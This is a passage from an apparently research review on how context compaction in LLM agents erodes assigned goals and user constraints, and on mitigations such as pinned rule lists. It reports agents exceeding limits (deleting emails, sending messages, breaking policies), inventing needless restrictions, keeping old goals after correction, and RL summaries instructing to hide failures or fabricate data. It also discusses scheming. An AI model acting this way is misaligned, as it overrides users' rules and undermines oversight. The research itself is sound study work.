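*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested more directly whether false claims change behavior. Chu gave small open-weight models tasks with a fixed list of permissions, so that false claims about what needed approval could be identified. In one set of fresh tasks, 39 of 2,138 summaries contained a restriction that didn't exist and 15 contained a false permission. On the tasks used for development, 46 of 64 false restrictions appeared after the agent had already linked the action to approval in its reasoning, often as a guess such as "I might need approval".

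Chu then restarted agents from the moment of compaction with the false restriction replaced by neutral filler. On the development tasks, the agent asked for confirmation in 151 of 256 runs, down from 251. But in a test Chu had planned in advance, using new tasks, the number fell only from 126 to 119 of 148 runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58). Removing false permissions seemed to matter more. In an analysis Chu had not planned, the number of runs with unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 out of 120.

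When Chu replaced the false restriction with the correct permission instead of filler, only 43 of the 148 runs on the new tasks included a request for confirmation. Many of these agents had earlier asked for approval to act on the wrong target and been refused. Deleting the false rule did not give them the name of the right target, just as deleting the claim that no hook existed would not have given the coding agent instructions for building one.

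## Whether lost goals give way to trained defaults

An agent that has lost part of its instructions can ask the user, imitate its earlier work, follow a rule that the model made up while summarizing, or do what the model would have done without those instructions. Only the last is a return to the trained default. The coding agents that abandoned their plan may have followed a default or a misleading summary, and their final code would look the same either way. The hypothesis that lost goals give way to trained defaults therefore needs to be stated so that evidence could contradict it.

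### Three predictions

Suppose researchers run the canteen agent many times with different goals, each time through dozens of compactions. If lost goals give way to the trained default, the final menus should no longer depend on the assigned goal, just as the end state of a long chain of Bayesian learners doesn't depend on where it started. Agents that started out minimizing costs should end up planning the same kind of menus as agents that started out spending freely. Any lasting difference between the groups would mean that part of the original goal had survived.

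The menus should also match those of a control group that uses the same model, goes through the same number of compactions and has no goal beyond planning the menus. Without this group, researchers could mistake any agreement for a default. For example, both sets of summaries might end up with a vague line about watching the budget, which would make the menus alike but cheaper than the control group's.

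Finally, if lost goals give way to trained defaults, different models should end up with different menus wherever their defaults differ, as they ended up in different regions in self-play. If every model planned the same menus, the cause could be the task instead of the training. This would not refute the hypothesis, though, because models trained on similar texts may share a default.

Szeider proposes task-free runs as a baseline for predicting what agents do when a task is ambiguous. These runs are the right comparison only for an agent that has lost its whole task. An agent that is planning canteen menus and loses the instruction about cost still has menus to plan, so the relevant baseline is how the model plans menus when it is given no instruction about cost.

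### Why unusual constraints can't settle the question

Zahn and Chana chose 20 project decisions that a model would be unlikely to make by itself, such as seven retries instead of three. They write that the lost decisions "silently revert to reasonable defaults". But their design would make almost any loss look like a return to defaults, because an agent that forgets the number seven has few likely alternatives to the default of three. Their percentages also count only the decisions that the model retained, not what it did in place of the others.

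A better design would assign values on both sides of the default. Suppose a model allows three retries when nobody specifies a number, and researchers assign one retry in some runs and seven in others. If both groups end near three, the model has reverted to its default. If they end scattered between one and ten, the number has drifted at random. Researchers should also assign three retries in some runs, because random drift would change that number as often as the others, whereas a return to the default would leave it at three.

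A model that has lost information doesn't always guess, either. Whenever a summary of drug facts lacked the answer to one of Zahn and Chana's questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that it didn't have the information rather than inventing an answer. But those questions were directly about the missing facts. An agent writing code to handle failed requests has to pick some number of retries, and nothing prompts it to consider whether the user had specified one.

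### Comparing with a model that never had the constraint

The CONPACT tests come closer, because Wang and colleagues also measured how often a model follows a rule that nobody has given it. They combine the results in a measure called effective retention:

effective retention = (C − B) / (U − B)

C is the rate of compliance after compaction. B is the rate with the full history but no stated constraint, so it reflects the model's default. U is the rate when the researchers state the constraint after the summary. A result of 1 means compaction did not reduce compliance, and 0 means the model behaves as if it had never been given the constraint.

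For gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt on the tool-use records, compliance (C) was 58.5 percent, compared with 46.1 percent without any constraint (B) and an upper limit of 98.3 percent (U). Effective retention was therefore 12.4 / 52.2, or about 24 percent, meaning that compliance had fallen about three quarters of the way from the upper limit to the rate without any constraint.

With Pi's prompt on the chat histories, the same model's summaries kept none of the constraints. Compliance was 51.2 percent, the same as when the constraints were never stated, so effective retention was 0. The default hypothesis predicts this match. But guessing would also give about 50 percent, because the model was choosing between two answers. An average over 15 constraints doesn't show whether the model made the same choices it would have made if the constraints had never been stated.

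The test with free replies is more informative. Under one constraint, the model was supposed to draft messages and leave the sending to the user. After compaction, the user wrote "Email Sarah and let her know I'll be late", and the model called the tool that sends email, as it presumably would for anyone who hadn't ruled it out. Across the six constraints in this test, effective retention was only 5.5 percent. Counting unclear replies as violations would raise this to 8.5 percent, and counting them as compliant would lower it to −9.4 percent.

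However, effective retention is an imperfect measure of defaults, because B was measured on a history of about 100,000 tokens and C on a much shorter text, and length alone can change a model's answers. In the tool-use records, the method that deletes seemingly unimportant words kept none of the constraints, yet compliance was four points above B, which gives an effective retention of 7.5 percent. A better baseline would use a compacted history that had never contained the constraint. Wang and colleagues produced such histories but tested them only after adding the constraint at the end.

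They also compared each constraint only with its absence, so their results show behavior moving toward the model's unconstrained rate, but not that opposite instructions lead to the same behavior. There is slight evidence that the end point depends on the model. When three models read the same summaries, Gemma 4 complied least often, both after compaction and when nobody had stated the constraint.

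A return to the default does little harm when the default is what the user wanted. The word-deleting method kept fewer than 1 percent of the constraints from GitHub issues, but the model still chose the compliant answer 80 percent of the time. Many of these constraints may match good programming practice. The agents that produced the histories had also worked under the constraints, so the remaining text may have revealed the compliant answers. The researchers couldn't calculate effective retention here because deleting a constraint from a history doesn't remove its influence on the work recorded there.

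### What the replayed session adds

In the replayed coding session, most agents that lost the plan became more cautious, and Woolford and Suzuki describe caution as the default answer to an open question about modifying a program's internals. But every run began from the same bold decision, and the comparison group kept its whole history, so the experiment did not show how the model chooses without that history. To measure the default, researchers would have to give fresh agents the user's request and Pi's code, then count how often they chose the hook.

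The closest substitute is the group of agents that reread the copying code without first mentioning the hook, and 44 percent of them built it. Another 34 agents neither mentioned the hook beforehand nor reread the code, and none of them built it. If these agents reveal a default at all, it depends on whether the agent looks at the code, and even those that looked split almost evenly, so it isn't a fixed preference against hooks. All of these agents had also read some version of the compacted history, which could have pushed them toward or away from building the hook.

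### Following the recent context

An agent may instead drift toward whatever its context suggests, even if the model has no preference for it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with four older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each agent managed a fund in a simulated stock market. The system prompt gave it one of two conflicting goals, either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news articles and emails with arguments for the other goal, but never a direct instruction to switch.

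The drift score is the drop in the share of money invested according to the assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure. If an agent invests 80 percent of its budget according to its goal without pressure and 60 percent with it, the score is 0.2.

Agents drifted both from profit toward low emissions and from low emissions toward profit. When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents assigned profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents assigned low emissions. If the models had merely been returning to a preference for low emissions, pressure toward profit should have had little effect. The larger drift away from profit may still reflect such a preference, but Arike and colleagues note that the messages pushing agents in each direction may also have differed. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent to ignore the other objective completely,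 greatly reduced the drift.

Trained tendencies influenced which messages worked. An email that presented profit as a way to help pension funds worked better than a blunt demand. Context can therefore push a model in a particular direction, while the model's training makes some directions easier than others.

To find the cause, the researchers used another version of the task, in which the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to its main goal of low emissions. Longer temporary phases led to more drift afterward. When the researchers replaced that phase with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instruction was not the main cause. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random sentences, drift increased with the number of such replies. These results suggest that agents continue patterns from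 their own past behavior, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

Newer models resist the messages but can still drift when given the history of a model that drifted. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then had each model continue a run in which the older GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini without extended reasoning drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. All the models continued the same run, so the results might differ with another history.

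The most relevant test reversed the goal. A model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers changed its system prompt to low emissions and the same model continued for 10 more. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, although Sonnet with extended reasoning usually switched. A simple preference for profit probably doesn't explain Sonnet's behavior, because in a separate test it seldom kept to a profit goal when a user message asked for low emissions. But the news and emails also favored profit by then, so the model's own history may not have been the only cause. The reversal test also covered only the switch from profit to low emissions. In another test, Menon and colleagues told agents from the start to pursue low emissions first and profit later. Most of the newer models made that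 change with little drift, though Qwen3-235B and both versions of Sonnet did less well.

These results suggest that context shapes an agent's goals more than a single default does, since agents with different histories ended up pursuing different goals. None of the experiments used compaction, which removes most of the behavior that an agent could imitate. Some would remain, because Pi keeps the latest stretch of work word for word and the agent's files hold much of the rest. A canteen agent that has forgotten about cost would still find thirty weeks of cheap menus and might well plan another cheap week. Imitation would then preserve the assigned goal, while a return to the default would make the new menus noticeably different.

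### Rules that nobody gave

A model can also fill a gap by inventing a rule. In the summaries that Chu collected, false restrictions were more common than false permissions. A general default of caution could explain the restrictions but would not produce false permissions. Most of the false permissions distorted something in the agent's context. Of the 42 summaries with a false permission in the tests on new tasks, 18 followed an approval that someone had withdrawn, and 21 followed a remark by a person who had no authority to give approval, such as "cron tweaks don't need approval" (cron is a program that runs scheduled jobs).

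The apparent caution depended heavily on the prompt. The original system prompt said "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced this sentence with a statement that approval is needed only where the rules or the user's request mention it, the share of summaries with a false restriction fell from 5.0 to 1.8 percent on the development tasks and from 1.8 to 0.3 percent on new ones. Agents still asked for required approvals about as often as before. A small change in wording can therefore largely remove what looks like a trained default, though this doesn't prove that the old sentence caused the false restrictions, because the new sentence is itself a rule.

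Even if summaries rarely invent restrictions, those restrictions could matter over a long job. If each summary independently had a 1.8 percent chance of introducing a false restriction, an agent with 28 compactions would have about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.982²⁸). Chu's agents compacted only once, so the experiment can't show how long a false restriction lasts.

Some invented instructions are more troubling than extra caution. Chu cites two OpenAI reports about summaries that models wrote during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful results. In one case, a model followed task restrictions it had invented in an earlier summary. Other summaries contained instructions to hide failures or make up missing data. OpenAI flagged such summaries at a rate of 2.15 percent for one model and 0.27 percent for another. No user assigned these aims, and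 a model that drifted toward them would not be moving toward the helpful assistant that developers intend.

### Work that continues without its limits

An agent can also continue a task after losing the limits on it. In the inbox experiment, one agent's summary turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting emails, and the agent probably went beyond its trained default instead of returning to it.

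In one test in *Governance Decay*, agents violated a company policy in 60 percent of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when the policy was restored to the same summary. Only two of the paper's seven models broke policies more often after compaction than when they had never received them. The difference was clearest for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which broke policies in 16 of 27 runs after compaction, compared with 10 when it had never received them. This is weak evidence that momentum carries models beyond their default behavior.

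In complaints collected by Woolford and Suzuki, users of coding agents also describe momentum. Some agents act on plans before they are approved, and others redo finished work. Anecdotes can't show how common this is, but they show that compaction doesn't always make agents more cautious.

Researchers could distinguish momentum from a trained default by varying how much work the agent has done before compaction. A trained default would be the same after two weeks of menus as after thirty, but momentum should be stronger when the summary lists many half-finished steps.

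### What a pull would mean for stable goals

A consistent pull toward a harmless default could weaken harmful goals. Suppose an employee with ties to a food supplier secretly tells the canteen agent to favor that supplier's products. If repeated summaries bring the menus back to balanced nutrition, the secret instruction stops working even if nobody discovers it. But the same process could also remove a legitimate instruction, such as one to keep nuts out of the kitchen.

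These two effects may not balance. Salle and colleagues found that summaries omit limits on the work far more often than requirements for what to build. An agent could also relearn a preference for one supplier from its own files, because that preference shapes every order, whereas a ban on nuts leaves few traces. Repeated summarization could therefore preserve a harmful task while removing the restrictions on it.

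Some arguments about dangerous AI assume that an agent can hold on to one goal for a long time. Scheming is the covert pursuit of a goal that people would reject. Arike and colleagues, citing the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, write that it becomes much riskier when a model can follow its goal coherently over a long period. Menon and colleagues likewise regard drift as a current limit on deception. If summaries wear away the goals in an agent's context, the agent will find it harder to carry out a secret plan that takes weeks. It would also have to write the plan into summaries that people can read, or work it out again after each summary.

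Summarization doesn't erase goals that come from training, because every new context starts with the same weights. The model could return to a trained default after any number of summaries, even if a user had corrected the agent in between. Many copies of the model could also return to the same default without communicating. If the default were harmful, forgetting would make the agent follow it more consistently, because the agent would also forget the user's corrections.

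Whether a default counts as a goal depends on how the agent responds to obstacles. Arike and colleagues judge an agent's goals by its behavior and make no claims about its internal states. By that standard, a habit of planning nutritious menus starts to look like a goal if the agent finds another source of vegetables when the usual one closes, rather than simply planning meals without them. The runs without a task don't settle this, because Szeider recorded what the agents chose to do but did not try to divert them.

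Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also be less corrigible, meaning less willing to accept correction. In their reversal test, two models kept their old goal after the researchers replaced it in the system prompt. If those models were imitating their own history, compacting it when the goal changed might have helped them switch. Losing history can make an agent easier to control if the current instruction is in the system prompt, but harder if the instruction was in the lost history.

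### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would combine opposed starting goals, a control group without a goal, several models and dozens of compactions. Existing studies cover these parts separately. Arike and colleagues used opposed goals, and Wang and colleagues measured behavior without a constraint. Perez and colleagues ran chains of 50 rounds on six models, though their texts weren't goals.

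In the canteen, one group of agents would start with the goal of spending as little as possible, a second with the goal of spending freely, and a third with no spending goal. Each run would go through 30 compactions. A matching set of runs would keep the complete history, to show how much the agents drift without summaries. The researchers would then compare the price of a meal in the final weeks. The next table uses invented prices to show what different explanations predict.

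| Explanation | Goal: spend little | Goal: spend freely | No spending goal | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal survives in the summaries | $2.00 | $6.00 | $3.50 | Deleting the goal from the summary changes the price |
| The default takes over | $3.50 | $3.50 | $3.50 | Models with other defaults end at other prices |
| The goal drifts at random | Scattered | Scattered | Scattered | Identical runs end far apart |
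| The agent imitates its earlier menus | $2.00 | $6.00 | $3.50 | Swapping the stored menus changes the price |

The second row covers both summaries that merely stopped mentioning money and summaries that now name balanced nutrition as the goal. Giving the final summaries to another model would help tell the two cases apart. If a summary mentions neither money nor nutrition, the second model should plan according to its own default. If the summary names nutrition as the goal, the second model should plan nutritious menus whatever its default is.

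Chu has already passed summaries between models in this way. gpt-oss-20b asked for confirmation in all 72 runs when it continued from Qwen3-8B summaries that a program had flagged for false restrictions. It asked in 58 when the flagged sentences were replaced with neutral filler, so a claim in a summary can evidently influence a model that didn't write it.

The experiment should also include a side constraint, such as not placing orders without approval, and vary how many orders are half finished at each compaction. Momentum would be the better explanation if violations increased with the number of unfinished orders and were more common than in agents never given the constraint.

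Cost is the main obstacle. Researchers would need about a hundred runs per group to reliably detect a difference between 40 percent of runs ending near the default price in one group and 60 percent in another. Testing three groups on four models, with and without compaction, would therefore take about 2,400 runs. A small context window, like the ones of 16,000 tokens or fewer that Min and colleagues used, would reduce the cost by forcing compaction early. But each summary would then cover much less work than in normal use, so researchers would still need some full-length runs to confirm the result.

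## Ways to keep a goal intact through rewriting

Developers can protect an assigned goal without knowing what would replace it. They can store it where no summarizer rewrites it, rewrite the history less often, keep the original history for later reference, or improve the summaries. Most studies of these methods measure how well the agent finishes its task, which is weak evidence of whether it still follows the user's rules.

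### A separate list of rules

Wang and colleagues, who ran the inbox experiment, propose keeping side constraints in a list separate from the summary. After each user message, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, looks for instructions that are meant to last. It also receives the assistant's previous message, to help it interpret phrases such as "do that going forward", and the current list, so that it doesn't record a constraint twice. Its prompt tells it to include an instruction only if it would clearly still apply when the user asked an unrelated question several turns later. The model writes each constraint as one sentence with a short quotation as evidence, and the software adds it to the list. At each compaction, the scaffold places the list after the new summary.

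| Histories | Constraints kept by compaction | Constraints kept by the list | Compliance after compaction | Compliance with the list added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

Compliance was measured with the multiple-choice test, where guessing scores about 50 percent. With the full, uncompacted history, the same model complied in only 59 to 71 percent of cases. The list therefore probably helps partly by moving the rule to the end of the context, right before the next request.

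The advantage should grow over a long job, although Wang and colleagues tested only single compactions. The software never rewrites the list, so a constraint can be lost only if the extractor misses it when the user states it. If 93 percent of constraints enter the list, 93 percent are still there after 28 compactions, whereas a summary that kept 93 percent in each round would have 13 percent left.

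Wang and colleagues' test favored the extractor in one respect, because every constraint began with "For the rest of this session", the kind of signal the extractor is prompted to look for. "Don't act until I tell you to" has no such opening, and the extractor might discard it as an instruction for the current task. The results cover only the 15 constraints they wrote, not the inbox or the GitHub issues. The extractor missed constraints on actions most often, keeping 88 percent of them overall and 83 percent in chats. These include the rule against sending messages on the user's behalf, and breaking that rule is hard to undo.

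*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) describes a similar method in which a classifier labels the constraints and procedures in an agent's memory, and software copies them unchanged whenever it shortens the rest. A rule disappears only if the classifier mislabels it or the protected text outgrows the available space. *RECAP* (2026), a study of training agents to work with compaction, uses a simpler method, keeping the original task prompt outside every summary. This protects a goal stated at the start but not a rule the user adds later.

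An agent can still break a rule in its context, as 13 of 100 agents did in the inbox experiment after the researchers repeated the constraint. Software can enforce some rules directly. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a scaffold that requires the user's authorization before any high-risk action. The inbox agent's delete tool had no such check. This kind of check works whatever the summary contains, but a developer has to decide in advance which actions are risky, and software can't easily enforce an instruction such as "cite primary sources".

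### Facts in a database

Zahn and Chana store each fact as a separate entry with a subject, a relation, a value and a note of where it came from. For example, the entry for a decision against the caching technology Redis records the veto, the meeting and its date. To answer a question, a small model identifies the subject and relation. The software turns these into a key and fetches the matching entry, and a larger model writes the answer.

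The database kept all 20 project decisions through three rounds of compaction because compaction never touches it, while the summaries kept 46 percent. Finding the right entry is harder. The small model found it for every clearly worded question but for only 80 percent of unusually worded ones. For example, "Ki value of Erlotinib against EGFR" could miss an entry filed under "Ki for EGFR inhibition". When documents were nearly identical, searching by similarity of meaning, a common alternative, put the right one first only 20 percent of the time, whereas matching keys always did.

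A database also helps only if the agent looks something up. The test questions were about specific facts, but an agent choosing a cache has no particular reason to check whether a client once vetoed one. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent received ten facts and then audited a collection of 64 files 16 times in a single session. Without a memory system, the context contained none of the facts after 106 of 108 compactions. When software inserted the facts automatically, all ten were present after all 138 compactions, although the agent's own summaries contained all ten only 53 times.

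The agent without a memory system still listed all ten facts in its final report. It had pieced them together from files that the scaffold left on disk, so the study discounts that result. The result still shows that an agent can recover lost facts when the task requires them. Scaffolds can't insert thousands of entries at every step, so automatic insertion is better suited to a short list of rules. Details that the agent will know to look up can go in a database.

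### Rewriting less often

An agent can delete much of its history without rewording the rest. Salle et al. report that Lindenbauer et al. (2025) replaced tool results older than a fixed number of turns with a placeholder. In a bug-fixing test, their agent solved about as many tasks as one that used summaries, at lower cost. Both agents kept the original task prompt, so the comparison can't show which method better preserves the rules in it.

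Salle and colleagues tried a similar method alongside ordinary summaries. It keeps the name and inputs of each old tool call but replaces the output with the placeholder "[Old tool result content cleared]". The agent's scores on PaperBench, which tests whether agents can replicate research papers, stayed close to those with summaries alone. Placeholders leave the user's messages untouched, so they are less likely than summaries to lose the user's constraints. But they only postpone the first summary, because the messages and tool calls keep accumulating.

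Dropping the oldest turns works surprisingly well when the agent can look everything up again. In the simulated apps of AppWorld, Min and colleagues found that it matched or slightly beat summarization at limits of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. Summarization was clearly better only at the tightest limit, where agents solved 72.8 percent of tasks with it and 42.2 percent without it. The recent turns seem to show the agent where it is in the task. When Min and colleagues replayed the decision that had ended a task, agents with a summary under the tightest limit stopped in 45 percent of samples, compared with 77 percent for agents with only the recent turns. In the remaining samples, the agents kept working on a finished task. Dropping old turns is the worst option for rules that exist only in the conversation, and in CONPACT it lost nearly all of them.

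A larger context window also reduces rewriting. When Salle and colleagues raised the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, the average number of compactions per run fell from 15.1 to 2.0 for GPT-5.4 and from 27.7 to 0.8 for GPT-5.3-Codex. On ProgramBench, summaries lost more of the rules as compactions accumulated, so fewer compactions should preserve more of them, and a job that finishes without compaction keeps them all in context. Zahn and Chana note that a larger window costs more to use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered questions about 7,000 facts in its context almost perfectly, but each answer cost 57 cents, compared with 0.2 cents from a database, and 8,000 facts no longer fit in the window.

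### Checking a summary before using it

In ordinary compaction, the agent waits for the summary and then depends on it. Slipstream, built by Chen and colleagues, lets the agent continue with its full history while another process writes the summary. In that time, the agent usually completes about two more steps in web research and four in coding. A judge model then checks whether the summary contains the facts those steps relied on and supports the same plan. If the summary scores below 7 out of 10, the system repairs it before the agent uses it.

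Success rates rose by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points across all 12 settings that Chen and colleagues tested. In one, an agent running on Qwen3.5-9B fixed 30.8 percent of software bugs, up from 22.0 percent. Writing the summary in parallel without a judge made little difference to accuracy, so the improvement came from the check. Much smaller judges kept most of the benefit. The judge rejected only 5 to 9 percent of summaries in coding, but at a 7 percent rejection rate, about 30 percent of runs with five compactions would have at least one bad summary.

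The check covers only what the agent needs in the next few steps. In the inbox experiment, an agent might spend those steps listing more emails, so a summary without "don't act until I tell you to" would pass unless the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that 88 percent of the errors in coding appeared within three steps, but they measured only errors that had changed the agent's visible behavior. A missing ban may have no visible effect for hundreds of steps.

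### Keeping the full history

A scaffold can save the complete history to disk before each compaction and tell the agent where to find it, so in principle nothing is lost. Salle and colleagues compared this with three other changes to ordinary self-summarization, all at a threshold of 160,000 tokens. The table gives PaperBench scores, and "similar" means close to the same model's score with ordinary summaries.

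| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-summarization | Baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Placeholders for old tool results | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| Full history saved to disk | Similar | Similar | 0.24 |
| Reasoning removed before summarizing | Similar | 0.43 | Similar |
| Summaries by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 | Similar | 0.43 | 0.18 |

No alternative clearly beat ordinary summaries on any of the three tests. Each score comes from only three papers with two runs each, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Agents in these tests could also recover most of what they needed from their own files, so a saved history could add little. It is unclear from the scores whether a saved history would have protected the rules.

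An agent also has to realize that something is missing. An agent that needs an old test result will search for it, but one that has forgotten a ban has no reason to look. Woolford and Suzuki report that some agents in the replayed coding session noticed a gap and still didn't use their lookup tool. One wrongly believed that the summary mentioned a particular detail. Guidance about what compaction had removed did lead agents to look up earlier design decisions, so a saved history probably works better with a note on what to look for.

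Software can also do the searching. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that selects passages from the full archive for every new request. A passage left out once can return later in its original wording, so the system avoids repeatedly summarizing its own summaries. In coding sessions, it drew about 1.5 times as much from the oldest and newest tenths of the history as an even selection would have, and as little as 0.6 times as much from the middle. Keeping only the latest material left almost nothing from the oldest 40 percent, where users often state their rules. The system still has to detect when an old rule applies to a new request.

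### Asking for better summaries

Some information can't survive in a summary of fixed length. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must remember a growing series of coin tosses. Each fair toss adds one bit, so a summary with room for 1,000 bits can't hold more than 1,000 tosses. But a goal doesn't grow, so a ten-word instruction needs no more space after thirty compactions than after one. When a summary drops the goal, the model has usually used the space for something else, and better prompts or training could change that.

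Prompting the model to keep constraints helps, but not enough. Wang and colleagues added an instruction to Anthropic's summarization prompt to preserve every lasting constraint and state it explicitly. On the chat histories, the share of constraints kept rose from 1.3 to 24.8 percent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent for Qwen3-30B. The separate list kept 90.3 percent. The chats were the hardest histories, so the same instruction might work better on a single coherent job. But OpenCode's prompt also includes an instruction to record constraints, and the summaries on ProgramBench still lost many of them.

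Min and colleagues automatically improved the summarization prompt. Their system restarts an agent from the same point with and without a candidate summary and counts blocked and repeated actions. A second model then revises the prompt based on which of two summaries caused fewer. The resulting prompt improved success on AppWorld and also worked for a different model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which did better with it than with its full history. However, this procedure could favor summaries that omit the rule to ask for permission, because an agent that doesn't ask may have fewer blocked actions than one that does.

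### Training models to summarize

Several developers now train models to work from their own summaries. Salle and colleagues describe three examples. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, with self-summarization during reinforcement learning. ReSum trains a separate summarizer and adapts the agent to its output, and MemAgent trains a model to maintain a fixed-length memory while it reads. *CompactionRL* (2026) also includes compaction in each training run, so the model learns both to do the task and to write the summaries.

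Training a model to succeed at a task may teach it little about what to keep in its summaries. *SuffiCE* (2026) measured how many of the three-word phrases that mattered for later decisions were already in the summary. In a simulated science environment, a small Qwen model's summaries contained 28.6 percent of them before training and 8.8 percent after ordinary training with compaction. The paper's own method, which rewards the summaries more directly, reached 76.9 percent. In measurements taken during training, the ordinary method finished near its starting level, so neither set of measurements shows that it improved this aspect of the summaries.

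Another approach is to reward a summary according to how well a model can reconstruct the original from it. *SUMONE* (2026) used this reward to train a summarizer with only 2 billion parameters. Agents that used this summarizer, and had also been trained further on the task, scored 0.55 on a search test, compared with 0.57 for agents that wrote their own summaries, and their average cost was a quarter lower. But dropping a one-line prohibition from a 100,000-token history would hardly reduce such a reward, because the line is a tiny part of the text to be reconstructed.

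These results concern task scores, costs and useful phrases, not whether training makes a summary more likely to keep a side constraint. There is reason to doubt that it does, because training rewards an agent for finishing the task, and an agent that deletes emails without asking may finish sooner. In *RECAP*, the task prompt returns after every compaction, so a summary can omit the prompt's rules without lowering the reward. To teach a model to keep constraints, developers would probably have to add rules that appear only in the history and penalize agents for breaking them.

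Some scaffolds let the model choose when to compact, which could help if the model waited until it had finished a subtask. *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (2026) points out that researchers usually judge such methods by task success, which can't show whether a particular compaction did harm. It compares replays with and without compaction and finds that an agent's recent actions predict the harm only modestly. Better timing also can't protect a rule that the summarizer tends to drop no matter when it runs.

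### When a fixed instruction becomes wrong

A rule kept through every compaction can stay in place after it should have ended. Wang and colleagues define a side constraint as lasting until the user changes or withdraws it, or until the situation it covers ends, but their procedure only adds entries to the list. If a user says "wait for my go-ahead before you run commands" on Monday and "stop asking me, just run them" on Tuesday, the list will contain both rules. Two of the 15 constraints in CONPACT contradict each other this way, but each test history contained only one constraint, so the tests don't show how the model would handle the conflict. If the extractor mistakenly added a rule the user never gave, that rule would also stay on the list, whereas a summary might eventually drop it.

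Users often change their circumstances without mentioning the old instruction. In a case from *TRACE* (2026), a study of outdated memories, a user says they are always asleep by 10:30 p.m. Weeks of conversation later, the user mentions a new evening shift at a bookstore that gets them home after midnight. Then the landlord offers $100 off the rent for locking a gate at exactly 10:15 every night. The user never takes back the statement about bedtime, but an agent that still relies on it could recommend a deal they can't keep.

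The case comes from *STALE* (2026), which tests models on 400 such conflicts. Models that recognized an outdated memory did not always act on the new information, and questions worded as if the old situation still held often misled them. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) gives a milder example. A user asked for resources on Indian classical music, and the agent recommended suitable ones but tied them to the user's earlier interest in Pacific Island texts.

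Keeping a link to the source helps only if the agent follows it. In the experiments of *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), an agent inherits one-line notes and can make a limited number of checks, each of which returns the original record and any later correction. A withdrawn constraint looks the same as a valid one until the agent checks it. A scaffold could avoid some of these checks by storing each rule with its date and the user's exact words, replacing the rule when the user changes it, and occasionally showing the list to the user. *STALE* supports part of this approach, since a system that resolved conflicts when it stored new information did substantially better.

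### Drift with the goal still in view

Pinning a goal does little to prevent drift while the agent can still read the goal. In Arike and colleagues' stock-market simulation, agents drifted even with the goal in the system prompt. More forceful wording helped, so a pinned goal should be explicit about what it overrides. In later tests by Menon and colleagues, a model's general tendency to prioritize the system prompt over other instructions poorly predicted how well it resisted drift. How readily models adopted another agent's drift also depended heavily on the setting, and the results differed in a simulated emergency room.

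If agents drift by imitating their own earlier behavior, removing that behavior from the context may correct the drift. A summary could do this if it described the state of the work neutrally and a pinned instruction supplied the goal. Nobody has tested that combination on agents that had already begun to drift. Replacing old tool results with placeholders would probably not help, because the agent's own messages and actions would remain in the context for it to imitate.
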